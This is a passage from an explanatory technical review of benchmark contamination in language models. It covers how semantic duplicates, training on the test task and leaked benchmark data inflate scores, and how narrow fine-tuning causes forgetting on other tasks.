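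If the rise is real, it reflects more than memorization. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that their duplicates were rich enough to require some generalization. Claude Opus 4.5 had written several new solutions to each exercise. Each solution passed the exercise's tests and had an explanatory comment above every line of code, so the data could teach general programming skills.

This also makes it harder to support the general claim that gains stop at the edge of the benchmark. HumanEval is the only closely related benchmark in the experiment on which the model's score could easily have risen or fallen, and a gain seems to have carried over to it. Most of the evidence for the claim comes from TrueDetective, which is too hard for the model, and ARC Challenge, which tests something else.

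### A 5% share of duplicates

Fine-tuning on nothing but duplicates exaggerates what an accidental leak would do. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran a diluted version on three base models, which had been through pretraining only. The clean copy of each model trained on 10,000 ordinary SFT examples. For the contaminated copy, they swapped 500 of these examples for semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four per mystery. A third copy got 500 exact duplicates instead. Each copy answered every question 20 times. These are the accuracies in percent after ten passes through the data:

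| Model | Half of MuSR | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points in all three models. Differences this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. This result is firmer than the evidence in the paper's first version, from February 2026, which had only a noisier experiment on two models and called the evidence on unseen items mixed.

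The two Qwen models show both recall and shallow generalization. After training on exact duplicates, they got nearly every seen item right and also improved on the unseen ones. An auditor comparing the seen and unseen halves would find a gap of 24 to 34 points after exact duplicates but only 3 to 7 after semantic duplicates, even though both inflated scores on the unseen half. Unlike the Qwen models, Olmo 3 did not improve on the unseen half after training on exact duplicates, although the difference from semantic duplicates could be due to chance (p = 0.084).

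Spiesberger and colleagues call this amount of contamination realistic, which is debatable. They derived it from MBPP, where 40% of the texts they sampled from the 0.1% closest to an item were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training texts. But MBPP consists of short Python exercises, which people often reinvent, and the rate for MuSR in Olmo 3's actual training data was zero. Even the MBPP rate is uncertain, because their appendix gives tens to a hundred duplicates per item among some 350 million texts, while 4 in 10,000 would be about 140,000. The lower count may include only the matches they checked.

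The number of passes also matters. By the tenth, the model has trained on each seen mystery 40 times, counting all its versions. After five passes, Olmo 3 showed no clear gain on either the seen or the unseen half. About half of its later 11-point lead on unseen items comes from the clean copy getting worse after that point. Qwen3.5's lead is harder to dismiss, because its contaminated copy was already more than 12 points ahead on the unseen half after five passes.

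### Practice without any test items

A model can get the same kind of boost without a leak. In 2024, Palavalli and colleagues found that training GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, on in-domain data can help as much as training it on the test data itself.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how far such practice distorts comparisons between published models. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because around then developers' reports began to mention practices such as mixing instruction data into pretraining. They then fitted this equation:

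A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are at equal computation. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Next, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the older models rose from chance level by tens of points, while the newer ones gained little. Accuracy still rose steadily with pretraining computation, so the fine-tuning did not simply push every model to the same score.

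As a check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created a lead themselves by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. The lead disappeared again when both groups were given the full preparation.

This doesn't yet rule out that newer models had memorised leaked MMLU questions, but changing the question format largely does. Evaluators usually score ARC Challenge and HellaSwag by "cloze", comparing the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer without listing the options. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. On MMLU, their lead disappeared under cloze scoring. Memorised questions could hardly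 produce this pattern. The newer models had got better at answering multiple-choice questions and didn't necessarily know more.

They also measured how much models since November 2023 had raised the best accuracy at each level of computation. After the correction, only about a sixth to a fifth of the apparent progress remained. These are base models from 2024 and earlier, so the figure can't be applied to current ones.

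The correction needs suitable task data, which doesn't exist for every benchmark. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces this data with one example from the benchmark, followed by reinforcement learning on the remaining test questions. The mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA rank models quite differently when evaluators test the models directly, but the rankings largely agree after this preparation. The agreement is a good sign, though both rankings could still be wrong.

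### Bringing useful tasks into distribution

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would give every model the same preparation before the test rather than discourage practice. They compare such practice to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers let everyone train that way, and athletes came to regard it as excellent training.

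*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that openly prepares models for benchmarks. It scores 10 million web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a classifier on the scores, and uses the classifier to filter the whole pretraining collection. Even the top-ranked documents have a similarity of only about 0.5 to the examples, so the method seems to work mainly by finding related text rather than copies.

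Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to their own work. If developers can bring every common task into the training distribution, it may not matter whether a model could have done those tasks without training on them. People find LLMs useful, and perhaps that requires only shallow generalization over a very wide range of tasks.

They accept this as a valid position but reply that anyone who holds it should say so, because it departs from the assumptions of empirical risk minimization, the theory behind testing on held-out data. They add that even perfect interpolation, filling in between familiar examples, may not be equivalent in practice to handling unfamiliar tasks. They also warn that their results do not debunk benchmark gains, which they consider partly shallow but not illusory.

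The strength of the objection depends on the benchmark. MBPP's exercises resemble work that programmers want done, so a model that has practised thousands of them is more useful for that work. Solving generated murder mysteries with two suspects has little practical use. MuSR matters only as a sign that a model can reason through a long text, and a developer who adds 20 points by teaching the recipe makes that sign less reliable without making the model better at a useful task. The altitude comparison is limited in the same way, because the medals in Mexico City were for running there, whereas people use a benchmark score to predict how a model will do elsewhere.

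## How the same training lowers scores on other tasks

A model uses the same weights for every task, so training that raises its score on one benchmark can lower its scores on other tasks. A network trained on new, narrow data can lose earlier abilities, a problem researchers have studied since the late 1980s under the name catastrophic forgetting. Despite the name, the loss can be small, and some of it can be reversible.

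Training on leaked benchmark items can make a model forget other tasks in three ways. It changes weights that the model also uses for other inputs. It can also change the model's internal features for inputs similar to the leaked items but not for other inputs, so that the output layer no longer suits both. Finally, the model can learn the benchmark's answer format so thoroughly that it answers everything in that format.

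### A linear example

For example, a model might have two weights and predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Pretraining has found the correct weights, (1, 1). The model then trains on a leaked item with the input (1, 0). The correct answer is 1, but the answer key has 2 because of a quirk in the benchmark.

Gradient descent changes the weights only in the direction of the input it is fitting, so the weights move from (1, 1) to (2, 1).

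| Input | Correct answer | Before the leak | After fitting the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), leaked | 1 (answer key: 2) | 1 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In general, fitting a leaked input x with label y changes the prediction at another input x′ by

Δ(x′) = (y − w·x) · (x·x′) / (x·x)

The first factor is the gap between the label and the model's prediction before training. The second is the overlap between the two inputs, which is 0.6 for (0.6, 0.8) and zero for (0, 1). Training on the leaked example doesn't change the prediction on the other input if the model already predicted the label correctly or if the inputs don't overlap.

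A label that corrects an error helps in the same way. Suppose pretraining had ended with weights (0.5, 1) and the answer key gives the correct answer, 1. Training on that answer moves the weights to (1, 1), which raises the prediction at (0.6, 0.8) from 1.1 to the correct 1.4.

Training on correct labels can also make other predictions worse. If pretraining had ended with weights (1.5, 0.5), the errors in the two weights would nearly cancel at (0.6, 0.8), where the model would predict 1.3 and the correct value is 1.4. Training on (1, 0) with its correct label would fix only the first weight, and the prediction at (0.6, 0.8) would drop to 1.0. Most benchmark answers are correct, so this case may be more relevant to real leaks than the case with a wrong label.

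How much a model forgets depends on the direction in which its weights move as well as the distance. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this with a small network trained to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Three measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers on the digit task, which explained 96%. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so forgetting depended mostly on how much the model's answers on the digit task had changed.

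### Distorted features

Deep networks turn an input into features, then combine them in an output layer, often called the head. This gives errors another way to spread. Suppose a model predicts v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where the sum in brackets is a single feature and v is the head. When v = 1 and b = (1, 1), the model makes the same predictions as the correct linear model.

If we now train v and b together, in very small steps, on the input (1, 0) with the label 2, the weight b₂ doesn't change, because its input is zero. Both v and b₁ grow together until each is √2, about 1.41, and their product is 2. The prediction at (0, 1) is v · b₂, so it rises from 1 to 1.41, even though this input has no overlap with the leaked one. The head has adjusted to a feature that changed for the leaked input, so it now gives the wrong result for inputs whose feature stayed the same.

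Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, call this effect feature distortion. They proved that it occurs in two-layer linear networks and then looked for it in image classifiers. In one experiment, they trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. They compared fine-tuning the whole network with linear probing, which trains only the head and leaves the features unchanged.

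Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on new images from the training distribution, against 82.9% for linear probing. On the out-of-distribution test sets it averaged only 59.3%, against 66.2%. Linear probing was more accurate on eight of the ten out-of-distribution sets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were designed to replicate the original datasets closely. Stopping training earlier didn't close the gap. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution data to choose the best stopping point, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

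The 7-point gap is accuracy that fine-tuning failed to gain, not a drop from an earlier score, because the networks had no head for these tasks before training. The proof also relies on a head that starts from random or zero weights and has to change a lot. When Kumar and colleagues trained the head first and then the whole network, out-of-distribution accuracy rose to 68.9%, better than either method alone. Language models already have a trained output layer, so fine-tuning on leaked text should distort their features less, unless the labels force a large change, as in the example with v and b. Of the three routes, this one has the least direct evidence in language models.

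### When the answer format takes over

The effect of answer format is much easier to see. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) describes fine-tuning mT5, a multilingual Google model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. The only answers are "True" and "False". After 300 training steps, the model answered "True" or "False" to 90% of trivia questions, even though each prompt included a worked example of a proper answer. After 500 steps, it did the same for more than 99% of requests to translate English into German. The fine-tuned model also wrote "True" when asked to summarise a news story about a Grand Prix.

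Wang and colleagues also showed that the model learns the format before it learns the task. They shuffled the RTE labels, so the model could learn only that answers are "True" or "False". At the start of training, the weight updates from the shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction as those from the real data. After 400 steps, their similarity had dropped to about 0.2. A short exposure to a benchmark could therefore cause most of the harm that comes from learning its format before the model has learned much about the questions.

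Their remedy is further evidence that format caused much of the loss. They first froze the model and trained a short removable prefix, so that the prefix would learn the format. They then trained the model with the prefix attached, and removed the prefix for all other tasks. The model did about as well on the fine-tuned task as with ordinary fine-tuning, and its scores on other tasks fell much less.

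*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes task performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. It attributes some apparent forgetting to a loss of alignment alone, so a model's score can fall sharply even though the model still has the knowledge it needs.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen inside a network. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on facts about two groups of fictitious people, A and B, and then on new people whose answers overlapped only with those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed early in this second stage. It partly recovered as training continued, although the data no longer included group A, and then slowly declined.

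To explain the collapse, they analysed a smaller model in which all facts share some structure, such as the way people phrase a question. If α is the strength of the shared part and δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts, the internal state h of every old fact moves at the rate

dh/dt ≈ −α · δ̄

The overlap from the linear example here affects every old fact at once. The new answers all lie in one region of the vocabulary, so their error signals point the same way and shift every old fact towards that region. The shift hides the old facts but mostly preserves the differences between them. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared shift from the smaller model, its recall of group A returned almost completely. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the error signals largely cancelled and the model forgot slowly and steadily.

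Palit and colleagues studied invented facts, not benchmarks. But the answers in a multiple-choice benchmark are all A, B, C or D, which makes it about as concentrated as training data can be. Their account would therefore predict that training on one leads to sharply lower scores on tasks with other kinds of answer.

### LLaMA-2 on benchmark training sets

The founding experiment on the damage from leaked benchmarks fits this prediction well. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) took four open models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on benchmark data alone. The largest was Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. One version of the experiment used only MMLU's official training set, which its makers compiled from other question-answering benchmarks. Another used the training sets of all 16 benchmarks in the study.

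The table gives LLaMA-2-7B's scores in percent on ten of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Answer | Original model | MMLU training set | All training sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choice | 42.95 | 51.61 | 52.15 |
| AQuA, mathematics | Choice | 14.17 | 25.59 | 33.46 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | Written | 12.96 | 2.43 | 23.88 |
| C3, reading in Chinese | Choice | 37.72 | 78.10 | 78.31 |
| CMRC, reading in Chinese | Written | 8.98 | 0.00 | 24.22 |
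| RACE-Middle, reading in English | Choice | 28.45 | 34.25 | 61.88 |
| CoQA, reading in English | Written | 25.88 | 0.00 | 57.70 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | Choice | 71.68 | 81.96 | 88.72 |
| HellaSwag, common sense | Choice | 55.34 | 49.46 | 61.08 |
| ARC-Easy, science | Choice | 72.52 | 61.87 | 76.60 |

Training on MMLU's training set raised the MMLU score by nearly 9 points and cut the GSM8K score by more than 10. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gain came at the expense of tasks unrelated to MMLU, such as mathematics. But answer format explains the largest losses better than subject does, because scores collapsed on all three benchmarks that require written answers, including GSM8K. The score rose by 11 points on AQuA, which also tests mathematics and differs from GSM8K mainly in being multiple choice. In Chinese reading comprehension, the score more than doubled on C3, which is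 multiple choice, and fell to zero on CMRC, which requires written answers.

The rises have a similar explanation. Random guessing on AQuA's five options would score 20%, so the original model, which scored 14%, must often have failed to give a usable choice. Much of its gain probably came from learning to pick an option. Questions in English are also unlikely to have taught the model enough Chinese to add 40 points on C3.

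Scores rose on seven of the 15 benchmarks other than MMLU and fell on eight. Five of those eight were multiple-choice, like MMLU, so a difference in format doesn't explain all the losses. The ARC-Easy score fell by more than 10 points, even though MMLU's training set includes questions from the ARC benchmarks. One possible reason is cloze scoring, where practice at choosing a letter may not help.

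After training on all 16 training sets, LLaMA-2 scored higher than the original on every benchmark, including those with written answers. The same data had mixed effects on phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Its score fell from 28.5% to 14.9% on GSM8K and from 41.9% to 18.7% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Adding the test sets raised these scores to only 22.8% and 34.2%, still below the original model's, so a model can get worse at a benchmark even when its training data includes the test set.

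Zhou and colleagues then tested three of the models on tasks that weren't in the leaked data. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. In XSum, it summarizes a news story in one sentence, and in HumanEval it writes short programs. The XSum score measures how much of the reference summary's wording the model reproduces, and a HumanEval problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts works. "Leak" means training on all 16 training sets. The last two columns show scores after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. This tuning used the Alpaca dataset for the text tasks and CodeAlpaca for programming.

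| Model | Task | Original | Leak | Instruction tuning only | Leak, then instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LAMBADA | 46.10 | 46.00 | 45.40 | 43.50 |
| | XSum | 7.54 | 6.84 | 8.34 | 8.25 |
| | HumanEval | 2.44 | 3.05 | 14.24 | 12.20 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | LAMBADA | 56.50 | 53.20 | 54.00 | 46.20 |
| | XSum | 8.31 | 0.19 | 3.50 | 2.61 |
| | HumanEval | 4.27 | 1.83 | 9.15 | 6.71 |
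| LLaMA-2 7B | LAMBADA | 68.20 | 61.00 | 60.30 | 53.60 |
| | XSum | 8.67 | 0.25 | 8.64 | 8.55 |
| | HumanEval | 26.83 | 8.54 | 28.66 | 20.73 |

The losses varied a lot between models. GPT-Neo hardly changed, and its small rise on HumanEval came from solving one more problem out of 164. LLaMA-2 fell from 44 solved problems to 14, a drop far too large to be chance.

Instruction tuning helps to distinguish hidden abilities from lost ones. LLaMA-2's XSum score fell almost to zero after training on leaked data, then recovered to within 0.1 of the clean model's score after instruction tuning. The model could evidently still summarise, but its answers had probably become too short or taken the wrong form. On LAMBADA, the model trained on leaked data was 7.2 points behind the clean one before instruction tuning and 6.7 points behind after it, so this loss looks more lasting. On HumanEval, the gap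 narrowed from 30 problems to 13.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that a leak may make a model less able to adapt to new tasks. They report that on HumanEval the leaked models improved only about 80% as much as the clean ones, but in their table that ratio roughly fits the final scores, not the improvements. LLaMA-2 gained 12.2 points from instruction tuning after the leak and only 1.8 without it. OpenLLaMA gained 4.9 points either way, and only GPT-Neo gained less after the leak. Two of the three leaked models ended up behind because they scored lower before the tuning, and there is little sign that they learned more slowly.

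### The missing control

These experiments show that training on benchmark data alone can make a model worse at other tasks. They don't show that the leak was responsible, because any narrow training might have had the same effect. The change in a score has two parts:

S(leak) − S(original) = [S(narrow) − S(original)] + [S(leak) − S(narrow)]

S(narrow) is the score of a copy of the model trained for equally long on equally narrow data from outside the benchmarks. The first bracket is the effect of narrow fine-tuning, and the second is the effect of the leak itself. Zhou and colleagues had no such copy, so they measured only the sum of the two effects.

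The leaked data that Zhou and colleagues used makes the second bracket even harder to estimate. The losses on LAMBADA, XSum and HumanEval followed training on the benchmarks' training sets, which many researchers don't count as contamination. Zhou and colleagues also trained models on the actual test items, but they didn't report how those models scored on the three outside tasks. They acknowledge that mixing the leak into ordinary pretraining data might give different results. When Spiesberger and colleagues later mixed a small share of leaked items into ordinary data, performance on sister benchmarks was stable.

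The instruction-tuning results provide a partial control, since Alpaca is not a benchmark leak. Tuning on Alpaca lowered the original LLaMA-2's LAMBADA score from 68.2% to 60.3%, a slightly larger drop than the leak caused. It also cut OpenLLaMA's XSum score by more than half. The leak may therefore have harmed LAMBADA scores no more than ordinary fine-tuning does. However, Alpaca is a poor match for the leaked data because it covers many kinds of request and has longer answers, and Zhou and colleagues didn't match the amount of training.

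Scores can also move a lot during training on ordinary data. The copy of Olmo 3 that Spiesberger and colleagues trained without the leak gained nearly 8 points on the unseen half of MuSR, then lost most of them. Without that copy for comparison, they could have mistaken either change for an effect of the leak.

### Narrow training without a leak

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured how much narrow training lowers scores on other tasks when it isn't meant to simulate a leak. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and tested them on the others, on competition mathematics and on two sets of safety tests. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the rest, in percentage points. A negative loss means the average score rose slightly. SFT used correct answers written by a larger Llama model, and RL used a common method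 called GRPO.

| Model | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

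The MMLU row is close to the control that Zhou and colleagues lacked. Chen and colleagues split MMLU into 12,000 questions for training and 2,042 for evaluation. The total of 14,042 matches the size of MMLU's official test set, so by a strict definition the training data was leaked, although none of it appeared in the evaluation.

Countdown is cleaner evidence because Chen and colleagues generated their own puzzles. The task is to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. After SFT on these puzzles, Llama lost 36.4 points on other tasks, almost as many as after SFT on MMLU. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's on ordinary requests, fell from 41.6% to zero. Training on fresh puzzles with correct answers can therefore do at least as much damage as training on leaked test data.

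Equally narrow SFT on other data would probably have caused most of the losses that Zhou and colleagues found. Their results can be explained without assuming that benchmark items do additional harm. But the two sets of experiments used different models, training data and tests, so comparing them can't show what share of the losses is due to the leak itself.

Narrow training doesn't always do this much harm, since Olmo 3's scores on general tests fell only slightly. Broader training tends to do less harm. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 widely used models with the versions they were trained from and found mostly low to moderate forgetting. Training base models on worked reasoning brought large gains in mathematics and logic, while knowledge of culture suffered most.

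Harmon and colleagues counted individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. An average score can hide these losses, because a model that forgets 10% of the answers and learns another 10% keeps the same score. They also subtracted the losses expected from guessing. For a test with k options, where a is accuracy, the expected share of lucky guesses that later turn into errors is

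F_chance = [(1 − a_before) / (k − 1)] · (1 − a_after)

If a model scores 60% on a four-option test both before and after training, about 5% of the questions will appear forgotten by chance alone.

Even the corrected figure doesn't show whether the model has lost knowledge or stopped using it properly. Harmon and colleagues saw the format problem in models trained further on programming data. Such a model may answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which makes the answer hard to extract. Including examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

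### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, RL improved performance on the trained task more than SFT did in three of the six comparisons, and it barely lowered scores on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same advantage in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so they could compare SFT and RL at equal performance on the new task, and the RL versions still lost less performance on other tasks.

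Both groups attribute this to the source of the answers. SFT raises the probability of a given text, however unlikely the model was to produce it before. RL can only reinforce answers that the model already produces, so training usually leads to a solution close to the model's existing behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on the digit task by constructing correct training labels that required the smallest possible change in the network's outputs. The network forgot even less after SFT on these labels than after RL. The small change in behaviour therefore protected the old abilities, and RL was one way to keep the change small.

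The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting is less certain in language models. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, compared with 96% for the small network. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. In one clear exception, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU with its own correct answers, collected before training began. Its outputs changed less than after training on the larger model's answers, but it lost more on other tasks (34.6 points against 28.9). Training a model on its own answers helped only when Chen and colleagues collected new ones as the model changed. Collecting them once per pass through the data was enough to remove most of the forgetting.

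*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the internal effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. The model learned the new task faster with SFT than with RL, but SFT disrupted more of its existing circuits, the groups of components that work together on a task.

This suggests that the same leak would do less harm in RL than in SFT. A benchmark solution in SFT data is usually someone else's text, which the model is trained to imitate word for word. In RL, the leak may consist only of questions and final answers, and the model writes its own solutions. This is a prediction, since none of these experiments compared leaked with non-leaked data. RL's advantage also has limits. In a simple simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL began to cause forgetting when the new task was far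 from anything the model already did. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after SFT and RL in released reasoning models, which were trained on much broader data.

### Small models trained on HELM

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) report even more extreme results from training models directly on test items. They used six versions of the older models BART, T5 and GPT-2, all with fewer than 250 million parameters, and the ten public tests in HELM-lite, which include MMLU, GSM8K and translation. In one design, they trained each model on one test and evaluated it on the other nine. In the other, they trained it on nine tests and evaluated it on the tenth.

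The smallest BART, with 23 million parameters, scored 82.8% on MMLU after training on nine test sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on the public leaderboard in May 2025, scored 80.9%. The small BART scored zero on OpenBookQA, the one test set missing from its training. When Hasan and colleagues left out MMLU instead, the small BART scored 0.4% on MMLU.

Hasan and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but they don't report what the models scored before training. A BART or GPT-2 of this size could probably solve almost no GSM8K or competition mathematics problems to begin with. The near-zero scores therefore show that memorising nine tests didn't help with the tenth, but not that the training made the models worse.

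The small BART scored zero on OpenBookQA. The test has four options, so picking one at random would score about 25%, and the model was probably not naming an option at all. GPT-2 and the larger T5 scored close to 25% on MMLU when it was the test left out of training, which is about what guessing would give.

Two results don't fit the pattern of models doing well on tests they trained on and badly on the one left out. HELM-lite includes two versions of the Natural Questions test, one with a supporting passage and one without. Models trained on one version often did well on the other, with the larger T5 scoring 76% to 78%, probably because they had already seen many of the answers in training.

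The other exception is GPT-2's score of 96.7 on translation when translation was the test left out of training, which is higher than its scores after training on that test. It's probably a mistake, because six of the other nine scores reported with it match those of the larger T5 to two decimal places, and that model scored 1.3 on translation under the same conditions.

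## When the leaked data come from another domain

The experiments described so far kept the leaked data the same and tested models on tasks increasingly unlike it. Zhang and colleagues, who study recommender systems built on language models, instead keep the benchmark fixed and vary the leaked data. A loss in their experiments is therefore a lower score on the benchmark itself, not on an unrelated task. They report a "dual effect", in which leaked data from the benchmark's own domain raise the score and data from other domains usually lower it.

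### The task and the leak

Their main benchmark is MovieLens-1M, which contains about a million ratings of about 3,900 films by 6,040 people. A recommender reads the titles in a person's history and scores other films by how likely that person is to enjoy them.

Zhang and colleagues measure success with AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a film someone liked, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They also report a per-user AUC, which they compute separately for each person and then average.

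Per-user AUC and ordinary AUC can differ. Suppose a recommender gives 0.9 to a film Ana liked and 0.8 to one she disliked, and gives 0.4 to a film Ben liked and 0.3 to one he disliked. It ranks each person's films correctly, so the per-user AUC is 1. The ordinary AUC also compares films across people. Ben's liked film scores below Ana's disliked one, so only three of the four pairs of a liked and a disliked film are in the right order, and the AUC is 0.75.

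Zhang and colleagues contaminate Vicuna-7B, an open chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA, by training rank-8 LoRA matrices on interaction records turned into text. For films, each text contains a list of titles from someone's history, a request for the next title, and the answer. The clean model is Vicuna-7B without the LoRA matrices. They build the same recommender on both models, with the same settings, and compare the scores.

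For MovieLens-1M, the 10% in-domain sample contains about 100,000 interactions and should include about a tenth of the test interactions. The out-of-domain data come from six other datasets and amount to 60% of the target's size.

The detailed comparisons cover three recommenders. TALLRec fine-tunes the language model on instructions for the recommendation task. CoLLM-MF and BinLLM also use collaborative information, meaning patterns in which people like the same items. CoLLM-MF feeds these patterns into the model as vectors, while BinLLM writes them into the prompt as binary codes.

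### Gains and losses on the same test

The table shows AUC on MovieLens-1M, with the relative change from the clean recommender in brackets.

| Recommender | Clean | In-domain leak only | Out-of-domain data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALLRec | 0.70 | 0.88 (+25.0%) | 0.52 (−25.6%) |
| CoLLM-MF | 0.72 | 0.82 (+13.9%) | 0.63 (−12.2%) |
| BinLLM | 0.74 | 0.85 (+14.6%) | 0.62 (−15.5%) |

All the percentage changes that Zhang and colleagues report are relative, so TALLRec's 25% gain is a rise of about 0.18 in AUC. Relative changes also understate the losses, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. After out-of-domain training, TALLRec falls from 0.20 above chance to 0.02 above it, losing nearly 90% of its advantage over guessing.

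This loss is surprisingly large because the method later fine-tunes the model on the film task, which should repair at least the damage from learning the wrong answer format. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, ordinary instruction tuning restored LLaMA-2's summaries after a leak.

Mixing in-domain and out-of-domain data has a smaller effect, which can raise or lower scores. With 5% in-domain and 30% out-of-domain data, per-user AUC fell by 3.9% for TALLRec but rose by 5.0% for CoLLM-MF and 2.0% for BinLLM. With 25% in-domain and 45% out-of-domain data, it rose for all three models, by 5.5%, 12.4% and 6.3% respectively.

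The direction also depends on the base model and the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues built BinLLM on four base models and tested it on films and on Amazon-Book, a dataset of book purchases and ratings. These are the AUC scores with a mixed leak:

| Base model | Films, clean | Films, contaminated | Books, clean | Books, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.738 | 0.782 (+6.0%) | 0.821 | 0.746 (−9.1%) |
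| Qwen 2 7B | 0.748 | 0.776 (+3.7%) | 0.827 | 0.789 (−4.6%) |
| Llama 8B | 0.754 | 0.736 (−2.3%) | 0.831 | 0.804 (−3.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.795 | 0.783 (−1.4%) | 0.863 | 0.876 (+1.5%) |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, both Llama models got worse on films and the larger one improved on books. This contradicts their description of inflation on films and degradation on books across every model family. They also attribute the unpredictability to the randomness of the leaked data. If a different random sample can turn a gain into a loss, one sample per model is too few to tell whether a mixed leak raises or lowers the score.

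### Format or subject

Zhang and colleagues also tried three of the outside datasets one at a time. Last.fm (music) and Amazon-Sports (sports goods) clearly lowered the scores, but Epinions (reviews of consumer products) made almost no difference.

They attribute this to format. In both the Epinions and MovieLens records, the model is given a person's past items and has to predict the next one. The Last.fm records use interest tags, and the Amazon-Sports records use product attributes. By their explanation, the model also memorises the Epinions records, but these contain no test answers and don't interfere with how it processes a film history.

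Format is a plausible cause of the difference, since it also accounted for the largest losses when Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 on multiple-choice questions. Subject matter explains the difference poorly, because Epinions and Amazon-Sports both concern consumer products and neither is closer to films than the other.

The datasets also differ in size. Sixty percent of MovieLens-1M is about 600,000 interactions. Epinions has 664,824, but Amazon-Sports has 296,337 and Last.fm only 92,834. Matching the amount of training would mean repeating each Amazon-Sports record about twice and each Last.fm record more than six times. Without repetition, the three leaks would differ in size. Since there is only one dataset per format, the comparison can't separate the effect of format from the effects of repetition and quantity. Rewriting the same Epinions records in all three formats would be a cleaner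 test.

### Whether the gains add up

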